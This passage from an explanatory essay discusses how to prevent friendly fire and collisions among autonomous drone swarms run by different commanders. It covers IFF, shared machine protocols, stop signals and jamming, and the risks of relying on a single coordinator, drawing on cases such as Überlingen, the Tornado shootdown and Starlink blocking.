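IFF can only identify friends. A missing reply may mean a hostile aircraft, a broken transponder or a code that someone forgot to load. In the Tornado case, the transponder was broken and someone had forgotten to load a code. The senior officer who reviewed the British inquiry also proposed a simple check of every aircraft's IFF, by challenge and reply, after take-off. Putting secure IFF on thousands of expendable drones is harder, because the enemy will capture some and study the codes.

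A common picture can show things that IFF can't, such as where a friendly unit plans to fly in ten minutes. Ukraine's Delta system includes a layer for tracking friendly drones. The shootdown near Karbala suggests that such displays should show how many separate observations support each label, counting three reports based on one misread radar track as one.

With a shared machine protocol, drones from different owners would exchange short messages in a fixed format. B's drones might broadcast that they are friendly, will stay near the road until 6.20 and may start jamming if something approaches. A's drones could then turn away without waiting for anyone. A digital signature would make the messages hard to fake, but an enemy could still jam them, and B might not want to broadcast its position.

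Airliners' collision-avoidance systems already coordinate so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the system told a Russian airliner to climb while a human controller told it to descend. The crew obeyed the controller, the crew of a cargo jet obeyed their own system and also descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The comparison with autonomous battlefield systems is imperfect, because these aircraft had crews and their automation was simple. Still, a protocol between machines is reliable protection only if both sides have settled beforehand whether it outranks a commander's orders.

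The American company Shield AI says its Hivemind software flew one of its own V-BAT drones together with Hornet attack drones from another firm, Destinus, in a 2026 test in Oklahoma. The V-BAT relayed messages when jamming blocked the direct link from the ground, and the software changed routes and reassigned targets without human help, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя*, which repeats the company's account. At most, the test showed that one company's software could carry out one mission plan using drones from different manufacturers. It did not involve two commanders with different orders, so it could not show whether such software prevents a clash between them.

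A stop signal that all sides honour would work like the five-second pause in the 2010 crash. In the example, either overseer could halt both swarms for half a minute while someone checked who owned the jammer. The main difficulty is jamming, since a swarm that doesn't receive the signal keeps fighting. Designers can instead let drones attack only while they keep receiving fresh permission, but the enemy could then stop both swarms from attacking by jamming the permission signal. The better default depends on the task. A swarm that hunts emitters can usually pause without much harm, while one that protects a convoy from incoming drones can't.

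If more units can send the stop signal, mistaken halts of the whole force will be more frequent. A narrower signal, which stops attacks only on one named object or within one kilometre of it, would do much less harm if sent by mistake.

No single remedy covers all the forms. Zones prevent most collisions and much friendly fire, and they cost little, but frequencies need a separate plan. IFF and shared messages help with whatever crosses zone boundaries, and a stop signal is for cases the other measures miss. It makes sense to start with zones because they still work when the enemy has cut every communications link.

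### The single point of failure

Most of these remedies need a coordinator to draw the zones, keep the common picture or send the signal. Critics can fairly object that this creates a single point of failure. If the enemy jams, bombs or deceives the coordinator, every unit that relies on it suffers at once, whereas with separate commanders the enemy would have to disrupt each one to have the same effect.

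Recent events support the objection. In late January 2026 SpaceX, at Ukraine's request, blocked the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without authorisation. Euromaidan Press reported that Russian command and control collapsed across the front, and Beskrestnov called the result a "catastrophe" for the Russians. Starlink is a communications network rather than a coordinator, but Russian forces depended on it in the same way. A coordinator can also fail while it is still working, as the command centre near Karbala did when it confirmed the false missile and ordered the launch.

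The usual solution is a backup coordinator. If each coordinator is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is available 99.75% of the time. But if both use the same satellite link, one jammer cuts off both, and the figure stays close to 95%. The units must also know which coordinator is in charge, or they may get contradictory orders from the two.

The Tornado's loss shows that a unit without a coordinator is not safe either, since the battery that fired had the weakest connections. A coordinator also does much of its useful work before the fighting starts. If it is lost an hour after comparing the orders, drawing the zones and distributing the codes, the units keep the results and lose only its ability to respond to changes.

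The plan could then go out of date, as A's list did overnight. A cautious design would therefore narrow each swarm's permissions the longer it goes without contact. After ten minutes of silence, for example, swarm A might attack only emitters that the coordinator had already confirmed as hostile. This would protect B's jammer, but it would also protect any new enemy jammer, and an enemy who knew the rule would have a good reason to jam the coordinator first.
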